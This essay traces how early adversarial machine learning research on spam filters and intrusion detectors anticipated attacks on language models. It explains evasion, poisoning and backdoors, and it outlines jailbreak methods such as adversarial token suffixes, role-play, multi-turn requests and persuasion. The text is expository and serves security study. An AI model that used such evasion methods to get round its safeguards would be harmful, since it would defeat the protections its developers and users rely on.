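# What early adversarial machine learning predicted about the security of today's language models

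## The early field and how its predictions can be scored

Adversarial machine learning studies how machine learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail, and how to build systems that withstand such attempts. The field grew out of computer security. Between about 2002 and 2013, its researchers worked mostly on spam filters and on detectors of malicious software (malware) and network intrusions, and they described in some detail how an opponent would attack such systems. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, did not yet exist. These models now face attacks that the early papers describe in recognisable form, so it is possible to compare what the researchers expected with what happened.

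*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, dates the start of the field to 2004. That year, Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few careful changes to the text of a spam message could trick a simple filter while leaving the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Biggio and Roli wrote partly to correct a common belief that the field began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could fool image-recognition networks.

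### Filters, detectors and their opponents

Around 2004, learned spam filters were classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a few classes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) used a popular filter, SpamBayes, as its test case. SpamBayes counted tokens (words or other strings of characters) in mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages, and gave each token a score close to the probability that a message containing it was spam. To classify a new message, it combined the scores of the message's tokens using a standard statistical test that treated each token as independent evidence. It then compared the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or "unsure".

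Intrusion detectors watched network traffic or the behaviour of programs. In older designs, an expert wrote rules for normal and hostile activity, and the rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives that failure as the reason researchers turned to machine learning. A model trained on known traffic can flag whatever looks different, including uncatalogued intrusions. Malware detection also turned to learning. Autograph, a system from 2004, looked for machines that scanned the network as an infected machine does, then inferred blocking rules from the traffic those machines sent.

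All of these systems had opponents with money at stake. Biggio and Roli describe an underground economy that rewarded new tricks, and tools that let unskilled attackers use them. Their main example is spam. Spammers misspelled words that would identify their messages as spam and added words typical of ordinary mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an attached picture, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, much as websites distort letters to keep out bots, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features. Image spam later declined, but spammers kept inventing other ways to evade the filters.

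An opponent like this breaks an assumption that many learning methods make, called stationarity, which is that future inputs come from the same distribution as past examples. Training picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on past examples, usually with a penalty for complicated rules. Those errors are a good guide to future errors only if stationarity holds, and spammers have a strong reason to violate it. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues called analysing and strengthening learning methods when stationarity fails "the crux of the secure learning problem".

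The errors can also be described geometrically. A filter turns each message into a list of numbers, for instance 1 for each vocabulary word the message contains and 0 for each word it lacks. Each message is then a point in a space with one dimension per vocabulary word. Training divides that space into regions for spam and legitimate mail, and the border between them is the decision boundary. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, every word has a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and labels the message spam if the sum is above zero, so the boundary is the flat surface where the sum is zero.

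In *Wild Patterns*, a keynote talk that reuses the earlier title, Biggio (2025) works through a toy example of a spam filter. A message touting shares contains five words with the weights +2, +1, +1, +1 and +1, and the filter marks it as spam because the total is +6. The spammer misspells the first two words so that the filter no longer recognises them, which lowers the total to +3. The spammer then adds the word "campus", which has a weight of −4 because it points to legitimate mail. This brings the total to −1 and moves the message across the boundary to the legitimate side, though a human reader can still understand the tip. A neural network's boundary is curved instead of flat, which makes it harder to find a way across by hand, but the attacker's aim is the same.

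A false negative is a hostile input classified as legitimate, and a false positive is a legitimate input classified as hostile.

### What is different about a language model

A language model produces text. Its developer first trains it to predict each token from the tokens before it, using a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web. Nobody sorts this text into good and bad the way a user sorts mail, and there is too much of it for people to read more than a small part. In a later round of training, called tuning, the developer uses chosen examples and ratings of the model's answers to make it follow instructions and refuse some requests.

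People use the finished model through a prompt, the text it receives as input. The prompt can hold instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's request, and web pages, files or emails that the model needs for the job, all in one sequence of tokens. A language model may do what an email in its prompt asks, which a spam filter never does. SpamBayes had only three possible outputs, while a language model can write nearly anything. When it works as an agent, with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line, it can also act on what it writes.

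These differences change what an attacker can reach. A spammer could tamper with a spam filter's training data only by getting messages into the mail it trained on, but publishing a web page may be enough to tamper with a language model's. The attacker usually has to wait longer for the effect, though, because a language model's parameters typically stay fixed from one version to the next, whereas many spam filters retrained at short intervals on incoming mail. The damage can also be greater. A spam filter's false negative puts an unwanted message in an inbox, while an agent that misjudges a message may delete files or send them to a stranger.

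The idea of a decision boundary carries over quite directly from early adversarial machine learning to language models. A tuned model answers some requests and refuses others, so it has something like a boundary between them, though its developer never wrote that boundary down and cannot easily inspect it.

### The taxonomy and the game

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack works on the trained model, for instance by probing it. The second is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one input or a small set to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any error of the kind the attacker wants. The third is the security violation. An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted as normal, while an availability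 attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Two options on each axis give eight classes, although specificity is a continuum.

In this scheme, "attack" means only an attack on the learner. The Berkeley group reserved "intrusion" for the break-in that the learner is meant to detect.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues illustrated the scheme with a spam example for each combination of influence and violation:

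- Causative integrity: before a campaign starts, the spammer sends harmless messages that use the words of the coming advertisement in a different order. The filter counts words and ignores their order, so once it has retrained on these messages it lets the advertisement through.
- Causative availability: the spammer sends spam padded with words from ordinary mail. The filter trains on it, comes to associate those words with spam, and starts to block legitimate messages.
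- Exploratory integrity: the spammer leaves training alone and rewrites the spam, changing its headers or swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms, until the filter fails to recognise it.
- Exploratory availability: the spammer runs a large campaign with the victim's address as the sender. Bounced messages, holiday replies and angry answers flood back. They are not spam, and the victim can no longer find the real mail among them.

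Most of these come in a targeted and an indiscriminate version. In the targeted version a spammer has to get one particular advertisement through, while in the indiscriminate version the spammer has many variants and needs only one of them to work. The examples also include practical obstacles. Causative attacks fail if the filter does not retrain on the planted messages in time. A spammer who rewrites a message needs some way to see whether it arrived, and the rewritten advertisement may be too garbled to sell the product.

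*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as another kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to infer confidential information, such as facts about its training data. The 2006 paper had mentioned in passing that knowledge of the decision boundary might reveal something about the training set, but had not included this in its taxonomy.

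Huang and colleagues also described the contest between the two sides as a game in four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker, possibly knowing H, chooses a procedure A(train) for tampering with the training data and a procedure A(eval) for tampering with the inputs that the model will meet in use.
3. The defender obtains the training data, including whatever A(train) has put there, and H produces a model f from it.
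4. Inputs arrive, including whatever A(eval) has altered, and the defender's success depends on how often the model's answer f(x) to an input x matches the correct answer y.

An exploratory attack is the same game without A(train). The defender commits first and the attacker replies, and much depends on this order. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had made an assumption more favorable to the defender, who adjusted the filter in anticipation of the attacker's changes while the attacker kept playing against the old filter. The Berkeley group preferred to overestimate the attacker. Huang and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and they generally assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

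The first three steps describe language models well enough. A company trains and releases a model, and attackers then study it, sometimes after planting something in its training data. Step 4 is harder to apply because it depends on y. There is usually a fact about whether a message is spam, but a long answer to an ambiguous request may have no agreed y. Biggio ends the 2025 keynote by saying that the older research dealt with toy problems in a clear mathematical form, whereas attacks on language models are more realistic but security is ill-defined, because alignment (roughly, a model behaving as intended) has no clear definition. Any count of successful attacks on a language model therefore depends on somebody's judgement of what the model should have done, and different judges can reach different counts from the same outputs.

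### Old names and new ones

Researchers now mostly use other terms in place of the Berkeley names. Biggio and Roli equate causative attacks with poisoning and exploratory attacks with evasion, and Biggio's keynote arranges the current terms in a grid much like the Berkeley one. The table's middle column follows the keynote's grid, and the right-hand column extends it to language models.

| Berkeley term | Current term | Closest cases with language models |
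|---|---|---|
| Exploratory integrity | Evasion; adversarial example | Jailbreak; prompt injection |
| Exploratory availability | Sponge attack | Inputs that make the model waste computation |
| Causative integrity | Targeted poisoning; backdoor | Backdoor planted through web text or tuning data |
| Causative availability | Indiscriminate poisoning | Training data that makes the model worse in general |
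| Privacy violation (2011) | Model extraction; model inversion; membership inference | Model extraction; training-data extraction |

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it, and training-data extraction means recovering parts of the data on which it trained. Membership inference is a weaker attack that determines whether a particular record was in that data, and model inversion is an attempt to reconstruct what the training inputs looked like. A sponge attack increases the time or energy a model needs. In 2010, long before the term existed, Barreno and colleagues described a case in which a spammer sends many messages with pictures to a filter whose image analysis is slow, causing a backlog of mail.

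The fit is better in some rows than in others. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It resembles the spammer's rewording, since the user looks for a version of the request that falls on the wrong side of a learned boundary. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user. Often a third party has left the text in a web page or an email. Prompt injection fits less well because, although it may pass for harmless content as evasive spam does, it also contains instructions, which no spam filter could follow. The resulting harm can be of any kind in the left-hand column, from letting a bad file through to sending private mail to a stranger.

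"Exploratory" was also a broader term in 2006 than "evasion" is now. It covered any probing or offline analysis that yields information about the learner, which would have included the querying used in model extraction.

### The documents, and what kind of prediction they contain

The record of what the field expected is small, and it centres on the Berkeley papers of 2006, 2010 and 2011. The journal received the 2010 paper in April 2008, so parts of its argument are probably two years older than its publication date. *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008) proposes three lines of research: bounds on how far an attacker can influence a learner, the value to an attacker of different kinds of information and access, and techniques for secure learning. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), develops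 the same framework at greater length.

The Cagliari group contributed two papers. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) dealt with a widely used type of classifier, and *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* followed in 2013. Biggio sums up their main idea as treating an attack as an optimisation problem, which a computer can solve by taking small steps in the direction that most worsens the model's performance.

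The remaining item is a September 2012 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) report on its 22 invited presentations and its working groups, and name several fields outside computer security where the same problems might arise. According to the centre's page on the event, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), participants returned throughout the week to "an uneasiness with machine learning" and to practitioners' reluctance to use it for security.

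Agreement among these documents mostly reflects the shared views of one circle of colleagues, not independent confirmation. Anthony Joseph, Blaine Nelson and Doug Tygar co-wrote all three Berkeley papers and the 2008 list of open problems. Joseph and Tygar then organised the Dagstuhl workshop with Pavel Laskov of Tübingen and Fabio Roli of Cagliari, and Nelson coordinated it.

The early papers contain very few forecasts in the strict sense of statements that some event will happen by some date with some probability. They consist mostly of threat models, which describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Barreno and colleagues in 2010 call a threat model "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". Such a model may establish that a spammer who gets enough messages into the training data can make a filter block ordinary mail, but not how many spammers will try. Much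 of the rest consists of questions. The 2006 paper ends with a list of these, including whether online learning systems can avoid arms races and whether full knowledge of a system would make every exploratory attack trivial. The same paper describes its section on defences as speculative.

The taxonomy's axes cover nearly every possible attack on a language model. For example, an attacker either alters the training data or does not. It would have been hard for the taxonomy to be wrong, so the fact that an attack from 2026 fits into it is weak evidence of foresight. Better evidence comes from passages where the researchers made claims that could have turned out to be false.

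The early papers made a few predictions. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that exploratory availability attacks on the learning parts of systems were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wants to shut down a service and has no influence over its training will find easier ways to do it. They also wrote that known attacks by real spammers tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, but that causative attacks were more compelling to study because they were unique to learning systems and potentially more harmful. Huang and colleagues held the same view a year later. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had warned that rating an algorithm by its performance against one particular type of attack "would lead to an arms race", as adversaries devised types that the evaluation had left out. None of these statements includes a date or a number, but each implies something about which attacks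 should turn out common or harmful, or how long a defence should last, so later events can count for or against it.

### Five questions for each prediction

The claim that early researchers predicted poisoning is too broad to score as right or wrong. Splitting it into separate questions makes it possible to credit some parts of a prediction and not others.

1. Did this kind of attack reach deployed language models? A laboratory demonstration does not settle the matter, because a threat model already asserts that the attack is possible. What counts is an attack on a system that people were using.
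2. Did it work by the expected mechanism? An attack can have the predicted effect for a reason that nobody had described.
3. Did the attacker have the expected access and the expected goal? The early papers usually gave the attacker knowledge of the learning algorithm and often some knowledge of the training data, and they imagined people who wanted to sell things, break into networks or damage a competitor.
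4. Was it as common as expected? For most attacks the early papers are silent on this, and the honest score is then that they made no prediction.
5. Did the expected defence hold? The proposals of 2006 ranged from penalties on complicated models to randomisation and the hiding of information.

Readers who know the outcome tend to read it into old texts, so claims about what the writers expected have to be based on the original wording.

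Image spam shows how much the answers can differ for one prediction. Wittel and Wu in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied how spammers could evade filters by adding innocent words to a message. If their work is read as a prediction about the next few years of spam, the answer to the first question is yes, because spammers continued to evade deployed filters on a large scale. The answer to the second is no for image spam, which put the words in a picture the filter could not read instead of shifting the balance of words across a decision boundary. On the third, the spammer's goal was the expected one, to get an advertisement into an inbox, but the spammer only had to know that the filter read text, which is less than a good choice of innocent words requires. On the fifth, a defence built only on better word scores would have failed. The answer to the fourth depends on the date, because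 image spam was plentiful in 2006 and 2007 and declined afterwards. Scores for language models also depend on the date, and those that follow describe the position in December 2026.

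## Changing an input so that a model misjudges it

An attacker can evade a model by adding to an input without changing what is already there. Suppose a toy spam filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and a spammer's advertisement scores +4.5. The spammer knows some ordinary words that each have a weight of −1.2. Adding three of them lowers the score to +0.9, which is still blocked, but a fourth lowers it to −0.3, and the message goes through. The four words must be different because this filter records only whether a word occurs, not how often.

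In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, these numbers have a meaning. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The sum runs over the words in the message. A word with a weight of −1.2 is about 3.3 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and a score of +4.5 means odds of about 90 to 1 that the message is spam. After the spammer adds four such words, the odds fall to about 0.74 to 1. The filter treats the four words as independent evidence, although the spammer picked all of them for the same reason.

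### Good words

In 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried this on two real filters. They padded one very short spam message, an advertisement for a spyware remover, with words chosen at random from a list of common English words, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. SpamBayes gave the original message the highest possible spam score. With 50 common words added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 variants "unsure", and with 100 it labelled 943 legitimate. Words drawn from a whole dictionary worked much less well, since most dictionary words are rare in anybody's mail. With 100 of those added, SpamBayes labelled none of the variants legitimate.

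The other filter, CRM114, let nothing through. Common words tended to raise its spam scores, perhaps because the padding happened to contain sequences that it associated with spam. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, reported a rerun in which 781 of 1,000 variants passed with 100 common words. The unpadded message scored only 0.93 out of 1 in that run, so the padding didn't have to lower the score as much. Both tests used a single advertisement, so they show that the attack can work but give little indication of how much spam it would get through.

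A year later, Lowd and Meek measured that in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had sorted. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflected users' sorting mistakes. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

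| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the message look worse | Makes the message look worse |
| The commonest words in ordinary English (best list) | 898 | 845 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| Words that test messages showed to be good | 59 | 20 |
| The best words that test messages could identify | 29 | 9 |

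Random words backfired because so many spammers had already used them that the filters had learned to treat them as signs of spam. The methods in the last two rows require the spammer to have an account behind the filter. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter rejects it, which gives a message that is only just spam. The spammer then adds each candidate word to that message in turn, and any word that makes the filter accept it is a good word.

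The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was much easier to beat with well-chosen words. Training had put very large weights on a few words, and nine of those were enough to beat it. Biggio and Roli later noted more generally that a designer who compares classifiers only on ordinary data may pick the one that fails sooner under attack.

Lowd and Meek predicted that "any weakness of current spam filters will eventually be exploited". They thought a spammer could defeat even a filter that looks for lists of unrelated words by working words that make an email look legitimate into plausible sentences, perhaps written by a language model. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective, and they hoped filters could be retrained faster than spammers could find new words.

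### What a change costs

Padding has a price. A message with a thousand extra words costs more to send, and a spammer who swaps out too many selling words no longer has an advertisement. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built this into a game between a classifier and an adversary. Every change to an input has a cost, and the adversary gains a fixed amount when a hostile input passes. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that carries the input across the boundary:

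minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total drop in score ≥ the gap to the threshold

The adversary changes the input only if that minimum cost is less than the gain. In the toy filter, the gap is 4.5 and each word reduces it by 1.2, so the spammer needs four words. At a cost of 1 per word, the spammer changes the message only if delivering it is worth more than 4. When words have different weights and costs, the problem becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in the worst case. Dalvi and colleagues solved it to any desired precision by rounding the scores.

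Their defence runs the same calculation backwards. When a message x′ arrives, the adversary-aware classifier works out which spam messages the adversary would have turned into x′, and adds their probabilities to the case for spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the adversary would change into x′

The adversary-aware classifier therefore treats an innocent-looking message as suspicious if it contains exactly the words a spammer would have added. In a test on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody interfered. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware classifier missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed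 408 and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

The result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the adversary knows the filter's probabilities and believes the filter is still the ordinary one. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, with the adversary learning a new approximation of the classifier each time. In the version where spammers added words, the game never settled. Words that spammers overused stopped helping them, so they dropped those words, which then became useful again. The researchers called the real contest "never-ending" and expected that people would always have to step in, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

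### Mimicry

Researchers described a similar attack on intrusion detectors before the spam papers appeared. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a detector called pH. It watched a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as opening a file or starting another program. During training, pH recorded every sequence of six consecutive calls that the program made in normal use. Afterwards, it treated any six-call sequence not in this record as a sign of attack.

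To get past pH, an intruder who has taken over a program needs a sequence of system calls that does the damage and contains only familiar runs of six calls. Wagner and Soto compared two sets, the sequences the detector accepts and the sequences that achieve the intruder's aim. A mimicry attack exists exactly when these sets overlap, which a computer can check quickly. The second set is large because nearly every system call can be made harmless, for instance by asking to open a file that does not exist. The intruder can therefore put harmless calls between the harmful ones until the whole sequence looks normal, much as the spammer pads an advertisement.

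Wagner and Soto tried the method with a published attack on a file server. The original attack could not be made to evade the detector, because three of its calls never appeared in the server's normal behaviour. They replaced it with a sequence of eight calls that would give the intruder a lasting administrator account. Their program then found a padded version, more than a hundred calls long, with no unfamiliar runs. They checked this sequence against the detector's database but did not build a working attack from it. They expected that attackers would learn to evade a detector with this weakness routinely if it came into wide use.

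*Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) applied the idea to network traffic. It attacked PAYL, a detector that recorded how often each byte value appears in normal packets and flagged packets whose frequencies were too different. The attacker encodes the hostile code so that its bytes become common ones, then pads the packet to bring the frequencies closer to normal. Fogla and Lee proved that finding the best possible encoding is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This gave the defender little protection, because an attacker needs only an encoding that falls under the alarm threshold. Standard software also came within 0.2% of the best solution in an average of 6.5 seconds, and an attack spread over two packets was enough to evade PAYL at the two larger packet sizes they tested.

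In 2019 an attack of this kind worked on a commercial product. Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The security firm Skylight Cyber found that text strings inside a file strongly influenced its score, and that there were signs Cylance had made special allowance for a popular online game. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes taking strings from the game and appending them to malicious files. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

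CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the bypass's reported success rate at about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Cylance issued a patch within days, but the center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, did not expect an easy solution. It thought the features left in the model almost certainly gave attackers enough room for similar tricks. The bypass was nearly the same as the good word attack of 2005, except that it targeted a neural network instead of a table of word weights. The appended strings did not stop the malware from running, just as a spammer's padding does not stop a reader from following the advertisement.

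### Curved boundaries and gradients

Long before the Cylance case, there were reasons to hope that non-linear models would resist such attacks. A linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so an attacker can reuse a list of good words. In a non-linear model, a word's effect depends on the other words in the message, so a list that gets one message past the filter may not help the next. A curved boundary can also fit more tightly around the known legitimate examples, leaving less space for an attacker to move into.

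Biggio and colleagues put these hopes to the test in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, the 2013 paper from the Cagliari group. Let g(x) be the model's score for an input x, with a positive score meaning hostile, and let d measure how far apart two inputs are. The attacker starts from a hostile input x₀ and looks for a changed version x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

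The limit d_max stands for how much the attacker can alter without spoiling the input's purpose. The computer finds x by repeating one small step:

x ← x − t ∇g(x)

The gradient ∇g(x) lists how quickly the score rises as each number in x rises, and t sets the size of the step. Subtracting the gradient moves every number in the direction that lowers the score. If a step goes past d_max, the computer moves x back to the nearest allowed point.

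For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same at every point. Following it means adding the words with the most negative weights, which is the good word attack. On a curved boundary, the gradient changes as x moves, so the computer recalculates it at each step. It needs only the slope at the current point, not the shape of the whole boundary. A computer can do this easily because training a neural network already relies on gradients.

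The search can get stuck if its steps lead into a region unlike anything in the training data, where the score is flat. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective that favors values of x close to known legitimate examples. This term, which they called the mimicry component, makes the attack imitate normal inputs, as Wagner and Soto's padded sequence did.

Their first experiment used a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The plain attack quickly changed the classifier's answer for a 3, but the resulting picture did not look like a 7. With the mimicry component, the search took longer and produced a picture that looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The second experiment used PDF files, which can carry malware. The detectors counted how often certain keywords appeared in a file. Adding material to a PDF is fairly safe, but removing it may break the file, so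 the researchers allowed the counts only to increase. Even so, a modest number of additions let malicious files past linear classifiers, support vector machines with curved boundaries, and neural networks. The experiments changed only the keyword counts and did not produce working malicious files, so they fell short of a real attack.

Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper on image-recognition networks appeared in December 2013, asked a slightly different question. They fixed the wrong answer they wanted and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. With r for the change to the picture and l for the wrong label, they solved

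minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r within its normal range

The loss is low when the network answers l, and the constant c sets how much weight the search gives to keeping r small. The search found such a change for every picture tried, on several networks, and a person could hardly tell the new picture from the old one. The altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. Random noise had much less effect. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the network classified none of the adversarial examples correctly, but it still classified 51% of the pictures correctly after random noise about sixteen times as strong had made them almost unreadable.

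This result shaped how researchers thought about evasion for the next ten years. In the standard test, an attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255, and researchers counted how many pictures the network still classified correctly. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a "toy" problem that was useful because it was precise enough to compare methods, and they judge even this narrow problem largely unsolved. Failing the test shows that a network is not robust, but a network that passes may still misclassify pictures changed in other ways.

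### From a label to a refusal

A jailbreak applies the idea of evasion to a language model's refusals. Gradients help much less here than with images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. The step x − t∇g(x) usually gives a point that doesn't correspond to any text, so the attacker has to choose among whole tokens, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

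In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that gradients could still be of some use. They left the request as it was and added a string of tokens after it. A computer then altered the string piece by piece, using gradients to suggest which replacements to try, and kept the ones that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. In outline, the objective was

maximise P(agreeing opening | request + added string)

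The attack succeeded on models that their developers had tuned to refuse such requests. It is more like the good word attack than the adversarial picture, because the harmful part stays visible and the added text changes how the model responds to the whole input. The added strings were mostly gibberish, which any human reader would notice.

The objective also only approximates what the attacker wants. A model may begin by agreeing and then give a useless answer or refuse. With a spam filter, the attacker's aim and the quantity to minimise are nearly the same, because a message that scores below the threshold is delivered. Harmful answers have no equivalent score. Rando and colleagues describe how researchers first counted successes by searching the answers for certain phrases, then used a second language model as a judge. Many such judges count anything other than a refusal as a success,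 even when the answer is harmless. An attack on the model can also cause the judge to err. People without expert knowledge also have trouble telling whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

The limit on the size of the change also loses its purpose. With pictures, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the correct answer becomes "dog". The limit keeps the picture close enough to the original that the old answer is still right. But a developer who wants a model never to give out certain information wants this for every input. The user can therefore write a page of fiction or an entirely new prompt, and the attack still succeeds if the model reveals the information.

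By early 2025, according to Rando and colleagues, people were still better than automated methods at finding the most damaging inputs. Many of the successful attacks had the model play a character, spread a request over several turns of conversation, or used persuasion that works on people. Very long inputs and many random variations also weakened safeguards. Optimising over tokens was so inefficient that Rando and colleagues described it as close to random search. In image recognition, by contrast, automated attacks had found the worst cases more reliably than people could.

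The ranking is more reliable than any particular success rate, because companies often change a deployed model after someone reports a jailbreak, frequently without announcing it. A percentage measured one month may describe a system that no longer exists the next. The ranking could change too, because Rando and colleagues compared human attackers mainly with programs that search for odd strings of tokens. A program that uses a capable language model to write and revise role-play or persuasion would combine the methods people have found with a machine's ability to keep trying.

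### How well the prediction held

The early researchers were right in their broad expectation that an attacker who could vary an input would find a version that a learned model misjudges. This has happened with every major type of model since. Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters failed first, then support vector machines and neural networks, and now language models, so moving to larger and more flexible models did not end the problem. Lowd and Meek's expectation that people would exploit any weakness also looks sound for spam filters and language models. The Cylance case is weaker evidence for malware detectors, because the people who found and published that bypass were researchers.

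Some early work predicted the details better than others. The adversarial pictures of 2013 led people to think of evasion as a tiny, hidden change, which is a poor description of jailbreaks written by people. A role-play prompt can be many times longer than the request inside it, and nobody has any reason to hide it, because the person who writes the prompt also reads the answer. The spam researchers had never required the change to be small or invisible. Wittel and Wu added a hundred words to a message only a few lines long. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker was limited by the expense and other drawbacks of a change, including the damage it does to the message's purpose. That limit applies quite well to jailbreaks, since a user who disguises a request too heavily may get an answer to the disguise, such as a story with no usable information in it.

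The early work also expected attackers to know more about the model, and to calculate more, than most people who write jailbreaks seem to. Building a good word list and computing a gradient both require measuring the model in some way. Someone who tells a chatbot a sad story to get around a refusal relies on a general sense of how people respond to sad stories, and a model trained on human writing may respond similarly. None of the early papers describes this kind of attack, and they could hardly have done so, because spam filters can't be persuaded.

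Some would object that a jailbreak is not evasion, because evasion makes a model get a fact wrong, as when a filter labels a spam message legitimate and any reader can see the mistake. A language model that answers a forbidden request may have made no such mistake. Its training has rewarded it both for being helpful and for refusing certain things, and a clever prompt may lead it to help even though, if asked separately, it would correctly describe the request as harmful. On this view the failure is one of priorities, and calling it misclassification points developers towards the wrong repair. Better recognition would help a model that fails to identify what a request is for, but a model that recognizes the purpose and answers anyway needs a different kind of training.

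A jailbreak still fits the Berkeley definition of an exploratory integrity attack, because that definition doesn't mention the reason for the error. The model learned refusal from examples, and its response changes with the wording, so the user searches for wording that it won't refuse. Zou and colleagues found such wording with a method related to the 2013 one. Some developers also place a separate classifier in front of the model to screen requests. A harmful prompt that gets past it is evasion in the strictest sense, because the classifier has mislabeled the prompt.

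The reply succeeds for the screening classifier, and it justifies treating jailbreaks as descendants of evasion when asking whether the early researchers predicted them. The objection is stronger when asking how to deal with jailbreaks. Dalvi and colleagues could train a filter to expect disguised spam because each disguised message was still spam and they could label it that way. When each turn of a long conversation looks reasonable, developers first have to decide where the model should have stopped.

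## What attackers must know and how many tries they need

In January 2004, at a conference on spam at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, John Graham-Cumming showed how a spammer could use one spam filter to find the weaknesses of another. He had written POPFile, a free program that sorted email with a naive Bayes classifier. In his attack, a spammer sends the same message to a filter thousands of times, adding a few random words each time, and notes which copies arrive. A second filter trains on the results and learns which added words tend to appear in the delivered copies. The spammer then puts those words in the next advertisement.

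The spammer never sees the filter's word weights and needs to know only whether each message got through. In 2004 that was hard to find out. Wittel and Wu described one way, a "web bug" that reports back to the sender when somebody views the message, but they noted that it shows only that something opened the message. The programmer Jeff Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, concluded that the attacking filter wins if spammers get this feedback. He welcomed a Windows update that stopped Outlook Express from automatically loading remote pictures, which web bugs relied on.

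Attackers could get some of this information without sending test messages. In a mailing-list exchange the following month, another programmer suggested taking words from web pages and posts where the victim's address appeared. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this. His filter strongly associated about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address with legitimate mail, but the method worked less well than probing.

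Wittel and Wu thought Graham-Cumming's attack took too much effort to be practical against one person, but might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter configuration. A chatbot is an extreme case of this sharing because one trained model answers everybody. A prompt that one user discovers may therefore work for many others until the company changes something. Jailbreakers also largely avoid the feedback problem, since they see the model's answer directly.

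### The cheapest input that gets through

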